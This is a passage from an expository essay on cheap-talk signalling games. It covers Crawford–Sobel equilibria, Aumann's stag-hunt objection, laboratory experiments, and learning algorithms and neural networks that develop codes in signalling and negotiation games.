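The solution is t = 0.593. The new action would be 0.797, and a sender at 0.593 wants 0.713, which is 0.083 away from both the new action and the existing action of 0.63. All senders in higher states would gain from the claim and all those in lower states would lose, so the claim is credible and the two-interval equilibrium fails.

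| b = 0.12 | Babbling | Two intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Would the sender in state 0 gain by confessing? | Yes | No |
| Groups that would gain by announcing themselves | States below 0.173; states above 0.507 | States above 0.593 |
| No incentive to separate | Fails | Passes |
| Farrell's test | Fails | Fails |

We learn little about this particular equilibrium from the fact that it fails Farrell's test. Chen and colleagues note that when the uniform-quadratic game has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes. By the same calculation, babbling fails even at b = 0.3, where it is the only equilibrium, because a sender who sees a state above 0.267 would gain by saying so. The sender in the highest state always wants a higher action than any the receiver takes, so for any positive bias below 0.5, senders in some group of top states can make a claim that only they would want to make.

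Both tests reject babbling at b = 0.12, but they disagree about whether the receiver should believe the boast "above 0.593". Although a shared language settles what the boast means, whether to believe it depends on what else changes once senders start using it. Farrell assumes that the receiver still answers "high" with 0.63. If every sender who saw a state above 0.593 switched to the boast, "high" would come only from states between 0.26 and 0.593, and the receiver would answer it with 0.427. A sender who sees 0.55 wants 0.67 and would now also prefer to boast.

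### What happens when players keep adjusting

We can trace what follows the boast "very high" by having the receiver and then the sender choose a best response in each round.

| Round | "High" begins at | "Very high" begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.260 | 0.593 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.415 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.358 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.315 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.260 |

By the fourth round, the sender no longer uses "low". In the limit, the players are back in the two-interval equilibrium but with exaggerated words, so "high" means below 0.26 and "very high" means above it.

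Gordon and colleagues prove a general version. They show that repeated best responses lead from any starting point to the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the sender ends up using only the highest messages. They assume that the sender is biased upwards, Condition M holds, there are enough messages and both players respect the order of the words.

Even babbling is unstable if the players respect the order of the words. Suppose there are two messages and everyone says "high". The receiver then has to take an unexpected "low" as coming from state 0, and would answer it with 0. Senders in states below 0.13 prefer that to the 0.5 they are getting, so they start saying "low". The boundary between "low" and "high" then moves to 0.195, 0.2275 and on towards 0.26. This result depends on an assumption about how the receiver interprets a word nobody is using. If the receiver ignored an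 unexpected "low", nobody would gain by saying it and babbling would persist.

Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, asked which equilibria the players would return to after a small disturbance. If the sender has an upward bias and Condition M holds, only the equilibrium with the most intervals is stable in this sense. If the sender instead wants less extreme actions than the receiver at both ends of the range, the stable equilibrium may have one interval fewer than the maximum.

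Evolutionary arguments replace best responses with imitation or reproduction. Suppose a population playing Lewis's game has senders who always give signal 1 and receivers who always choose act 1. A few receivers who would answer signal 2 with act 2 do just as well as the rest, because nobody sends signal 2, so their number can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, a sender who gives signal 2 in state 2 does better than the other senders, and the code spreads. In an established signalling system, anyone who changes strategy does worse. Karl Wärneryd made an argument of this kind in 1993 for games of common interest, and Andreas Blume, Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel studied evolutionary stability in a wider range of communication games the same year. Chen and colleagues judge that evolutionary arguments are of limited use for selecting an equilibrium when interests conflict, because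 senders in different states want different equilibria.

### Announcing a plan

So far the sender has known a fact that the receiver needed. People also use cheap talk to say what they are going to do. The listener then has to judge whether the speaker will want to carry out the plan.

In the game called the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers opera. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0.

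If only one of them can speak, saying "I'm going to the football" leads both to go, which gives the speaker 2 and the listener 1. The message is what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, because a speaker who expects the other to believe it does best by going. It is also self-signalling, because the speaker wants the other to believe it only if it is true.

It is harder when both speak at once, since each would like to announce their own favourite. Farrell's 1987 paper on market entry dealt with the same problem. In the symmetric equilibrium without talk, each person goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet 4/9 of the time and each gets 2/3 on average. Now let both make one announcement. If the announcements match, they go there, and if not, they fall back on the equilibrium without talk. Let p be the probability of announcing one's own favourite. In a symmetric equilibrium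 both announcements must be equally good:

2(1 − p) + (2/3)p = p + (2/3)(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.8. The announcements match 32% of the time, which raises the chance of meeting from 44% to 62% and the average payoff from 0.67 to 0.93. A second round of announcements after a mismatch raises the chance of meeting only to about 66%, because each person holds out even more firmly in the first round. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which talk increased coordination in this game, and several rounds worked better than one.

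### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to play an equilibrium can still give neither player any assurance that the other will keep it. His example is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both hunt it (choice B), but each can catch smaller game alone (the safer choice, A).

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
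| You play A | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| You play B | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both playing A and both playing B are equilibria, and both players prefer B. Aumann concluded that an agreement beforehand to play B "conveys no information about what the players will do", because each player would say "I'll play B" whatever they intended. A player who intends to play B gets 9 if the other plays B and 0 otherwise, and one who intends to play A gets 8 if the other plays B and 7 otherwise. The announcement is self-committing, since a speaker who is believed does best to play B, but it is not self-signalling, since a speaker who intends to play A also wants to be believed.

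A player who chooses B while the other chooses A gets nothing. If q is the probability that the other plays B, then B yields an average of 9q and A yields 8q + 7(1 − q), so B is better only if q is above 7/8. Someone who thought the other equally likely to play either would choose A, which makes A the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, reports that noisy independent learners, which are programs that learn without communicating, also select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the higher payoff.

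Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that talk would get players to B anyway. The case for their view, given in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), is that a sender who expects the other player to believe "I'll play B" earns 9 by playing B and 8 by playing A. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions matters, because someone who has already chosen A has every reason to say B, while someone who speaks before choosing may decide to do what they said.

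### What people did in the laboratory

Charness tested this with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one player marked A or B on a form that read "I intend to play", the other read it, and both then chose. Both players received 70 if they both chose A and 90 if they both chose B. The games differed in what the players received when only one chose B.

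| Payoffs when only one plays B (to B, to A) | Senders who announced B | Both played B, with a message | Both played B, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 80 | 93% | 84% | 21% |
| 10, 80 | 95% | 88% | 13% |
| 0, 80 (Aumann's game times ten) | 99% | 86% | 17% |
| 10, 120 (prisoner's dilemma) | 79% | 2% | not reported |

In Aumann's own game, nearly every sender announced B, as he predicted. But 79 of the 89 senders who announced B also played it. That is 89%, just above the 7/8 (87.5%) that the receiver needs.

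Charness also had senders choose their action before writing the message, using the game in the second row. Behaviour then came closer to Aumann's prediction, and the results were not dramatically different from those without messages. Whether the remaining difference was statistically significant depended on the test. Farrell's point about the order of decisions seems to hold for people, even though the payoffs are the same in either order.

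Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found weaker effects and read them as support for Aumann. Both players in a pair sent messages, and B was again worth playing only for someone at least 7/8 sure that the other player would choose it. As Charness reports their figures, talk raised the share of B choices from 19% to 42%, although players announced B in 81% of messages. When both players had announced B, they played it only half the time. Clark and colleagues also ran a game in which A paid the same whatever the other player did, so someone planning to play A had nothing to gain by lying. In that game, when both players had announced B, they played it 96% of the time. The confidence needed to play B was slightly lower, at 4/5, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

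Talk increased cooperation in both laboratories, so players don't necessarily ignore a message just because a liar would send it too. But Aumann was right that the payoffs don't guarantee the message is true. Players in Barcelona earned more by believing a partner's announcement, while Clark and colleagues' players would have lost money by doing so. The studies differed in whether one or both players spoke, among other things, so they don't show why trust developed in only one of them.

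### Why promises fail in the prisoner's dilemma

The last row of the table differs from the second only in the payoff for playing A against someone who plays B, which is now 120 instead of 80. A is now better whatever the other player does, because it gives 120 rather than 90 against B, and 70 rather than 10 against A.

In the stag hunt, a player who is sure the other will play B wants to play B too. In this game, that player wants to play A, so a promise to play B is not credible. In every equilibrium of a single round, both players choose A, however long they talk first. Charness's players behaved much as this predicts. They still promised to play B most of the time, with the same form and wording, but they chose it in only 10% of decisions.

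The argument depends on each player caring only about their own payoff and on the game being played once. If each player received the sum of both payoffs, each would get 180 if both played B, 130 if only one did and 140 if neither did. Each would then want to match the other's choice, and an announcement could again help them settle on B.

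## Whether learning algorithms reach these equilibria

Charness's players could all understand the message "I intend to play". Two learning algorithms that start with meaningless symbols have no shared language, and neither takes into account the other's incentive to lie. Each repeats the choices that have earned it rewards. The equilibria of their game show where learning could stop, but not whether the algorithms will get there or stop at all. That depends on how long they keep experimenting as well as on the bias.

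### Learning with coloured balls

The simplest learning rule for Lewis's game needs only urns and coloured balls. The sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. Each urn starts with one ball of every colour, where the colours stand for signals in the sender's urns and for acts in the receiver's. In each round, the sender draws from the urn for the current state, the receiver draws from the urn for the signal it gets, and both put their balls back. If the act matches the state, each adds another ball of the colour it drew, which makes that choice more likely the next time the urn is used. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players need not know they are in a communication game.

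Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the first success comes in state 1 with signal 2. The sender now gives signal 2 in state 1 with probability 2/3, and the receiver responds to that signal with act 1 with probability 2/3. The expected payoff in the next round rises from 0.5 to 0.514. This small advantage makes further successes of the same kind more likely. In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that the pair coordinates perfectly in the long run, even though the game has other equilibria. The pair can end up with either of the two signalling systems, depending on chance. Researchers still use this set-up. For example, *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) begins with the same two-state game and an urn model of learning.

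The urn players escape babbling because each success adds a ball for both the sender and the receiver, so they move towards a code together in small steps.

With more than two states, learners can get stuck. Suppose there are three states and three signals, and the sender uses signals A and B interchangeably in state 1 and signal C in both state 2 and state 3. The receiver answers A and B with act 1 and guesses between acts 2 and 3 after C. They score (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 0.67. To do better, the sender could start using B for state 3, but the receiver has learned that B means state 1, so the experiment fails and neither agent adds a ball. Game theorists call this partial pooling. It is harder to escape than complete babbling, in which no signal has an established meaning that could interfere with a new use.

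Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff rises on average from round to round and converges. They also showed that if we link each state to the signals used for it in the final code, each separate cluster of links contains only one state or only one signal. Every code that meets this condition has some chance of being the final one.

The score of such a code is the number of clusters divided by the number of states. With two states and two signals, only the two signalling systems meet the condition, which fits the perfect coordination that Argiento and colleagues found. With ten states and ten signals, the condition allows a code with only two clusters, which scores 0.2, compared with 0.1 for babbling. Hu and colleagues give an example that reaches 80% of the maximum. Their theorem shows that poor codes are possible, but not how often they occur.

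### When a near miss costs little

A near miss earns nothing in Lewis's game but lowers payoffs only slightly in the uniform-quadratic game, so a code that groups neighbouring states can still be a good one there. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a version of the uniform-quadratic game with 21 equally likely states, 0.05 apart, and 21 messages. The sender is a tabular Q-learner. In every round, the receiver knows the sender's current policy, but not whether a particular message was an experiment, and chooses the best action given that knowledge. Their example is a rental platform such as Airbnb that suggests prices to hosts, who work out what the suggestions mean faster than the platform revises its algorithm.

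Success is the share of the receiver's loss under babbling that communication removes, so babbling scores 0 and full honesty scores 1. With no bias, 1,000 runs from each starting point gave these results.

| Sender's starting policy | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Full honesty | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Babbling breaks down because the receiver follows every small change in the sender's behaviour. Suppose that, by chance, the sender's estimate for one message is slightly too high in state 0.2. The sender will use that message a little more often in that state, and the receiver will respond to it with an action slightly below 0.5. This response raises the sender's payoff in low states and lowers it in high states. The sender's estimates for the message change accordingly, and the message soon comes to mean "low".

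Calvano and colleagues proved that a code can last only if states that share a message are neighbours, the middle state shares its message with no other state, and neighbouring groups of states that share a message differ in size by at most one state.

The condition on the middle state comes from experimentation. If the sender uses a message only when it experiments, the message carries no information and the receiver chooses 0.5. That is the right action in state 0.5, so the sender learns to use the message there.

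A group of four states next to a group of two shows why group sizes must be similar. The state in the larger group that is closest to the smaller one is one and a half steps from each group's average. If the sender in that state starts using the smaller group's message, that message's average moves towards the state and the other average moves away. The sender soon uses only the smaller group's message in that state, which leaves two groups of three.

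With 21 states, the worst code that meets all three conditions has the middle state on its own, followed on each side by groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states. It gives the receiver an expected loss of 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, for a score of 0.98. The worst runs that started from babbling had exactly this score. The guarantee improves as the number of states grows, because the size of the largest possible group grows only with the square root of that number. In Lewis's game, by contrast, adding states and signals allows worse codes.

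### How exploration spoils an honest code

None of the runs ended in full honesty, even when the sender started out fully honest and had no reason to mislead anyone. The cause is the random experimentation that lets the sender learn.

Suppose the sender is honest but sends a random message in one round out of ten. When the receiver gets the message for state x, its best action is 0.9x + 0.1 × 0.5. For state 0.1 that is 0.14, which is too high for both players. The message for state 0.05 would lead to an action of 0.095, which is much closer to 0.1, so the sender learns to send that message instead. The sender gains by exaggerating in this way, reporting a more extreme state than the true one, in every state from 0.05 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.95. As the sender learns to do this, the messages for the most extreme states come to cover several states each.

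By the end of training, the sender sent this kind of random message in only one round in a thousand, and at that rate honesty would be stable. But the groups had formed earlier, while the sender was still experimenting heavily, and once formed they were equilibria too. When Calvano and colleagues reduced experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always became fully honest.

### Neural networks on a circle

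Agents learn to communicate more easily when bias is zero. Condorelli and Furlan write in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2024) that machine-learning studies of agents with conflicting interests had mostly reported that the agents failed to communicate, as Cao and colleagues did for their negotiation game. They describe a 2021 study by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues as an important exception.

Noukhovitch and colleagues put the sender's target at a random point on a circle and the receiver's target b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends a single symbol. The receiver sees neither target and picks a point after getting the symbol. Each player's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. When b is 0°, the two players have a common interest. When b is 180°, their losses always add up to 180°, so their interests are strictly opposed. Without communication,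 each player loses 90° on average.

They tested seven biases from 0° to 180°, in steps of 30°. For each bias they trained pairs of small neural networks under 100 different settings, with five random starts per setting, and reported the setting with the lowest total loss. That loss grew with the bias. Below 120° the pairs did better than they would have without communication. At 120° the transfer of information became erratic and negligible, and at 180° the messages carried no information after some early instability. (When the messages were continuous numbers instead of symbols, more information got through, but in the most competitive games the sender was usually worse off for it.)

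These results come from the best of 100 settings, so they don't show what a typical pair of networks will learn. They are still good evidence that self-interested networks can learn to communicate.

Noukhovitch and colleagues thought their results matched Crawford and Sobel's theory. The general pattern does match, since agents communicated less information when their interests conflicted more. But Condorelli and Furlan note that nobody has characterised the equilibria for the circle, and the 4b step shows that partition equilibria can't exist there for any positive bias. Each arc would have to be longer than the one before it by four times the bias, so after a full turn the first arc would have to be longer than itself.

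The networks' behaviour fits this. Their losses settled but their policies generally didn't, so they seem to have exchanged information while constantly changing how they did it.

### Two Q-learners on a line

Condorelli and Furlan returned to states on a straight line, where the theory gives exact predictions. Their game has six equally likely states (0, 0.2 and so on up to 1), six messages and eleven actions spaced 0.1 apart. Both players are Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds, so neither can reward or punish the other for past behaviour. The simulation therefore resembles a large population of strangers more than a long relationship between two partners.

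Each learner chooses by a rule called softmax, which Calvano and colleagues also use. The probability of an action is proportional to

e^(estimated reward / τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how much the learner experiments. Condorelli and Furlan start it at 0.1, where an action that looks 0.04 worse than the best one still gets about two-thirds as much probability. After a million rounds the temperature is below 0.001 and the learner practically never tries that action.

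The simulations covered 101 biases between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each. With only six states, the best equilibria differ somewhat from those in the continuous game. Applying the same indifference conditions to the grid gives the following.

| Bias | Groups of states in the best equilibrium | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Every state separate | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.0167 |
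| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.0367 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.0667 |
| Above 0.3 | All states together (babbling) | 0.1167 |

Every run settled, typically within a million rounds, and most settled in an exact equilibrium. The exceptions occurred when the bias was near the point where full honesty stops being an equilibrium or the point where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, a player could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response.

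Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. As the bias rose, they tended to switch to the less informative one shortly before the other ceased to be an equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that this happens when the sender is nearly indifferent between the two. This is true in individual states but not of the sender's average payoff, because its loss exceeds the receiver's by b² in both equilibria, so the gap between them doesn't shrink. At a bias of 0.14, for example, the sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.14. Its own message leads to an action of 0 and the next message to 0.3, which is only 0.02 further from what it wants, so a little noise in the estimates could be enough to disrupt the more informative equilibrium.

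The learners did less well at low biases. Full honesty is an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was almost zero. By about 0.05 they were already using a less informative code, which is the best available only when the bias exceeds 0.1. In the six-state game, that code removes 86% of the receiver's babbling loss, whereas honesty would remove all of it. The common summary that learners end up at or near the most informative equilibrium therefore holds for moderate biases but overstates how well they do at small ones.

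Condorelli and Furlan varied how fast the temperature fell, so that a run took anywhere from about 200,000 rounds to 3.2 million. The slower runs, which allowed more experimentation, ended closer to the best equilibrium. The main results also held when the learning rate, the number of states or the shape of the losses changed. Extra messages made little difference because the sender learned not to use them. With only three messages, the learners tended to reach the most informative equilibrium possible.

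When higher states were less likely than lower ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than under babbling, while the sender did better. No equilibrium leaves the receiver worse off than babbling, so those runs can't have ended in an exact equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this result, but suspect it arises because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

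### A code that never settles

Calvano and colleagues then gave their sender a bias of 0.1 or 0.2 and kept the rest of the design the same. They had already proved that if this sender's policy settles, it settles close to an equilibrium. They now proved that for any bias above 0.025 (half the distance between neighbouring states), the sender can't settle close to any equilibrium. Together, these results mean its policy has to keep changing.

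Unused messages are again part of the reason. Take the two-interval equilibrium at a bias of 0.1, where the receiver answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.5 but gets 0.65. If a message is unused, the sender sends it only when experimenting, and the receiver answers it with about 0.5. The sender in state 0.4 eventually learns this and starts using the message, which breaks the equilibrium. If the sender instead uses every message, choosing at random among those with the same meaning, small accidental differences between them grow until they mean different things.

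In the simulations, the sender settled on one or more stable messages for groups of high states. Below a certain cutoff, nearly every state had its own message, but which message it was kept changing. A sender in a low state learns to copy the message of a slightly higher state, because the receiver responds to it with a higher action. This copying lowers the receiver's response to that message, so the sender in the higher state switches to the message of a state higher still. Eventually the sender uses the lowest state's old message only by accident. The receiver's response to it drifts towards 0.5, the sender starts using it in states near the middle, and the process repeats. Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator."

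The receiver knows the sender's policy at each moment, so changes in that policy do not confuse it. At either bias, both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

The sender's exaggeration drives this process, which benefits both the sender and the receiver because the messages are more precise. As in equilibrium, the exaggeration never raises the average action, because the receiver allows for it.

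A sender who could reason about the receiver's response would exploit precise messages at once, so the receiver couldn't rely on them. The Q-learner changes its policy too slowly to do this. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform may do better by letting such an algorithm make its recommendations, even if the platform could work out the best equilibrium itself.

Slow cooling led to full honesty with common interest, but with a bias, the more slowly the temperature fell, the worse the final cycles eventually became for the sender. A designer who doesn't know whether users share the platform's interests therefore has no single safe cooling rate.

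Calvano and colleagues also tried two ways of giving the messages a plain meaning, similar to those that Chen and colleagues used to select an equilibrium. In one, departing from the plain meaning slightly reduced the sender's payoff, and in the other, some receivers took every message literally. The learning patterns stayed much the same, and the sender came to use the messages with their plain meanings.

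### Why one pair settles and the other does not

Both experiments use a Q-learning sender with softmax choice, yet one ends in equilibria and the other in cycles.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Another Q-learner | Always gives the best response to the sender's current policy |
| Experimentation | Falls towards zero | Continues at a low rate |
| Number of states | 6 | 21 |
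| Result with a bias | Nearly always settles in or close to an equilibrium | Cycles |
| Payoffs compared with the best equilibrium | Similar or lower | Higher for both players |

In Condorelli and Furlan's game, the agents gradually stop experimenting. The sender then no longer tries messages outside the code, so the receiver stops revising its responses to them. If those responses give the sender no reason to switch, the code can last forever.

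In Calvano and colleagues' game, the receiver's answer to an unused message stays current because random experiments continue in about one round in a thousand. Over ten million rounds, the sender in any given state tries each message about 23 times through these experiments alone. The receiver always gives the correct answer to an experimental message, close to 0.5, and some sender near the middle of the range will want exactly that answer.

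The receiver's learning speed also matters, because a message whose meaning keeps changing helps only a receiver that keeps up. Calvano and colleagues show that their results extend to a receiver that has to learn, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. They suspect that a slower receiver would get less information and that the cycles might collapse into babbling, but they did not test this.

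Since the two studies differ in both respects, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Two experiments would separate the effects. One would pair a fast receiver with a sender that stops experimenting, and the other two equally slow learners that never stop experimenting.

### What the Crawford–Sobel bound limits

Garrido-Merchán calls the bound on the number of intervals "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed" and argues that informative protocols that aren't equilibria "will not survive training." On this view, a wider channel can't help two agents whose rewards conflict, and the coarseness of the code they learn reflects only how far apart their rewards are.

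The cycling sender is a counterexample. It is about as simple as a reinforcement learner can be, and it conveys more useful information than the best equilibrium allows. Crawford and Sobel's theorem limits what a sender reveals only in equilibrium, and a sender that is always partway through a profitable deviation is not in equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán is still right about each individual protocol, because none of the codes in the cycle lasts, but the agents keep exchanging information. The same bias produced different amounts of information when the sender cooled at different speeds, so we can't follow his proposal to read the conflict between two agents' rewards directly from the coarseness of their code.

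Calvano and colleagues proved that the sender can't settle, but the evidence that both players gain comes from simulations at two values of the bias. The counterexample also depends on a receiver who knows the sender's current policy or learns it very quickly, and few listeners know that much about a speaker. For learners that do settle, the most informative equilibrium is a good upper bound. Condorelli and Furlan's pairs stayed at or below it in the standard game, and more experimentation brought them closer to it.

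### Information between opponents

Players whose strategies never settle into an equilibrium can exchange information even when their interests are strictly opposed and no equilibrium gives either of them more than babbling does. Elliott Wagner proved this in 2012 for a game with cyclic payoffs, like those in rock, paper, scissors.

A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose that in Lewis's game the receiver wins when the act matches the state and the sender wins when it doesn't. If the sender gives signal 1 in 60% of the rounds with state 1 and 40% of those with state 2, a receiver who takes signal 1 to mean state 1 and signal 2 to mean state 2 wins 60% of the time. The sender then learns to reverse its habit, and the receiver loses more often than it wins until it learns the new one. As long as they keep adapting to each other in this way, the signals carry information except at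 the moments when the sender gives signal 1 equally often in both states.

The sender loses whatever the receiver gains from these signals, so the cycles can't benefit both players as they do in Calvano and colleagues' game. Learning also doesn't always sustain such cycles. At 180° on the circle, Noukhovitch and colleagues' networks soon reached a point where the messages carried no information for the receiver.

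## Self-interested and prosocial agents in the negotiation game

In the learning experiments so far, the sender had all the information and the receiver made all the decisions. In a negotiation, each side knows something the other would like to know, and nothing happens unless both agree. Cao and colleagues trained neural networks to play a negotiation game and reported that prosocial agents could use cheap talk effectively but self-interested agents couldn't. Noukhovitch and colleagues, whose networks communicated about points on a circle, also revisited this game in 2021, got different results and offered a different explanation.

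### How the game works

Agents A and B have to divide a pool of items that both can see. The pool has three types of item, with up to five of each. Each agent values each type at a whole number from 0 to 10 and can't see the other agent's values.

The agents take turns, starting with A. An agent can accept the other's last proposal, which ends the game, or make a new one. An accepted proposal is binding, and each agent scores the total value of the items it receives. If the accepted proposal allocates items that aren't in the pool, or if the turns run out before either agent accepts, both score 0.

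The agents can communicate through two channels, and the experimenters can switch each one on or off. With the proposal channel on, each agent sees what the other has proposed. With the symbol channel on, each agent can send a short string of symbols that have no meaning at the start of training. Only the symbols are cheap talk, because a proposal can bind the agent that makes it to the division it proposes.

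When the proposal channel is off, the agents still make and accept proposals, but neither can see what it is accepting.

Cao and colleagues drew the maximum number of turns at random in each game so that neither agent could count on making the final offer. If both agents knew there would be exactly ten turns, B would move on the tenth, when it is too late for A to accept anything new. B could only take A's last offer or leave both of them with nothing, so A could keep almost everything. Economists call this the ultimatum game.

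Here is an example with three apples, two bananas and one cherry.

| | Apples (3) | Bananas (2) | Cherry (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each to A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Value of each to B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The pair gets the highest total, 39, if B takes the apples and A takes the bananas. The cherry can go to either. If A takes it, A scores 21 and B scores 18. If A takes everything except the cherry, A scores 22 and B scores 5, for a total of 27. If A is self-interested, it prefers the second division by one point, but if it is prosocial and its reward is the total, it prefers the first by twelve.

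### What the scores mean

Cao and colleagues measured joint reward, which is the two agents' combined score as a share of the highest total possible in that game.

| Joint reward | No channel | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested pairs | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Prosocial pairs | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The symbols did not raise the self-interested pairs' joint reward, and they raised the prosocial pairs' by only 0.04. Most of the difference between the two kinds of pair was present without any channel.

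We can see why by working out how well a pair can do without communicating. If every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely, an item is worth an average of 5 to either agent and 6.82 to whichever agent values it more.

| How the pair divides the items | Average value per item | Approximate joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| One agent takes everything | 5 | 0.73 |
| A keeps the types it values above 5 and gives B the rest | 6.36 | 0.93 |
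| Each item goes to the agent that values it more | 6.82 | 1 |

The second rule requires A to know only its own values. A gives an item away in six cases out of eleven, when it is worth 5 on average to B, and keeps it in the other five, when it is worth 8 on average to A. The average value per item is therefore (6 × 5 + 5 × 8)/11 = 6.36. In the fruit example, this rule gives the best division without any messages.

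Two prosocial agents who never communicate can reach about 0.93 if B always accepts A's proposal. They can do slightly better if B accepts only when it has no strong preferences, which may be how they reached 0.95. Exchanging symbols closed four-fifths of the remaining gap to the maximum score. The code was therefore nearly as good as it could be, but this game leaves little room for communication to benefit prosocial agents.

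The self-interested pairs' scores are close to 0.73, the score when one agent takes everything. But a pair that splits every type equally also gets 0.73, so a very unequal deal and an equal one can have the same joint reward. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, B took nearly everything when self-interested pairs had no channel. When the agents could exchange symbols, they divided the pool fairly evenly, though their behaviour never settled down. The joint reward was almost the same in both cases.

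Pairs of self-interested agents negotiated an even split when they could see each other's proposals.

### What the symbols carried

Cao and colleagues also trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict an agent's hidden values from the symbols. The probe recovered B's values 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% of the time for self-interested pairs, compared with 20% by chance.

This is consistent with the joint rewards. If B reports its values, A has all the information it needs to find the best division, so one honest speaker is enough for a prosocial pair. The self-interested agents' symbols carried almost no information about B's values.

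The symbols could still have helped self-interested agents reach a deal. In games with exactly ten turns, self-interested pairs scored 0.74 with symbols and only 0.23 without a channel, a far bigger difference than in the games of random length. Since even a deal that ignores the agents' values brings about 0.73, a score of 0.23 suggests that roughly two-thirds of the games without a channel ended with no valid deal. With symbols, the agents seem to have reached a deal nearly every time, but the deals were no better than those they could have reached without knowing each other's values. Using a symbol to signal when the other agent should accept would be enough to produce this result.

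Lazaridou and Baroni report a warning from Ryan Lowe and colleagues that a drop in performance after researchers remove a channel doesn't prove that the agents were communicating through it. The extra parts of the network that handle messages may have made learning easier in some other way. The warning also applies to the 0.04 that prosocial pairs gained, but for those pairs the probe gives independent evidence that the symbols carried information.

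### What "prosocial" means here

Here, "prosocial" describes only an agent's reward, not a helpful or considerate personality as in ordinary speech. Two prosocial agents share the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest. Cao and colleagues therefore compared a game with a conflict of interest to one without, rather than comparing selfish and kind players in the same conflict.

Agents can also care about each other to some degree. Suppose each agent gives its own score a weight of 1 and the other's score a weight of β. If an item is worth u to A and v to B, A is willing to give it up only if

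u < βv

and B is willing to give it up only if v < βu. When β is 0, both want every item. When β is 1, they agree on who should have each one. For β = 0.5, A gives up an item only if it is worth more than twice as much to B. If u and v can be any numbers between 0 and 10, all equally likely, each condition holds with probability β/2, and for β up to 1 both can't hold at once. The agents therefore agree about a share β of the items and compete for the rest. Cao and colleagues tested only the two extremes.

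Most research on emergent communication has studied fully cooperative agents. Lazaridou and Baroni describe the field's representative studies as ones where the agents "share their reward," and name the negotiation game as a case with self-interested agents. According to Noukhovitch and colleagues, the scarcity of positive results with competing agents had encouraged a belief that emergent communication is purely cooperative.

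Cao and colleagues also put both types of agent in one community, where the self-interested agents profited from the prosocial ones. The fruit example shows how this can happen. A prosocial A gives a self-interested B the apples because B values them more, and asks for nothing in return. If A believes B's messages, B can get more by claiming that bananas are worth 10 to it. A then hands over the bananas too, which raises B's score by 8 and lowers A's by 16. The total falls from 39 to 31, so A's reward falls as well.

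B can benefit without lying, because it gets the apples anyway. But the honest code that works between two prosocial agents gives a self-interested partner the same reason to exaggerate that Sally had when she always wanted the demanding job.

### A misreading of the theory

Cao and colleagues thought their self-interested agents might have failed to communicate because the agents met only once, or because their interests conflicted too much. They based the second explanation on the theory of cheap talk, which they interpreted to mean that any finite divergence of interests ends communication.

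Crawford and Sobel proved the much weaker result that any bias rules out full honesty, but a sender with a small enough bias can still tell the receiver roughly what the state is.

Lore and Heydari (2026) give a similar account of the theory in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, writing that classical theory predicts babbling as "the only equilibrium outcome" when incentives diverge. A promise to cooperate does carry no information in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the game they used. But their language models played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end, and the single-round argument doesn't settle what players can achieve under those conditions. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), also on language models, correctly describes the theory as allowing cheap talk to influence outcomes "even among perfectly rational agents".

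Noukhovitch and colleagues corrected the misreading by pointing out that A and B usually value the items differently, so one agent's gain isn't always the other's loss. They inferred that some communication should be possible, but overlapping interests don't guarantee it. In the uniform-quadratic game, interests still overlap at a bias of 0.25, yet babbling is the only equilibrium.

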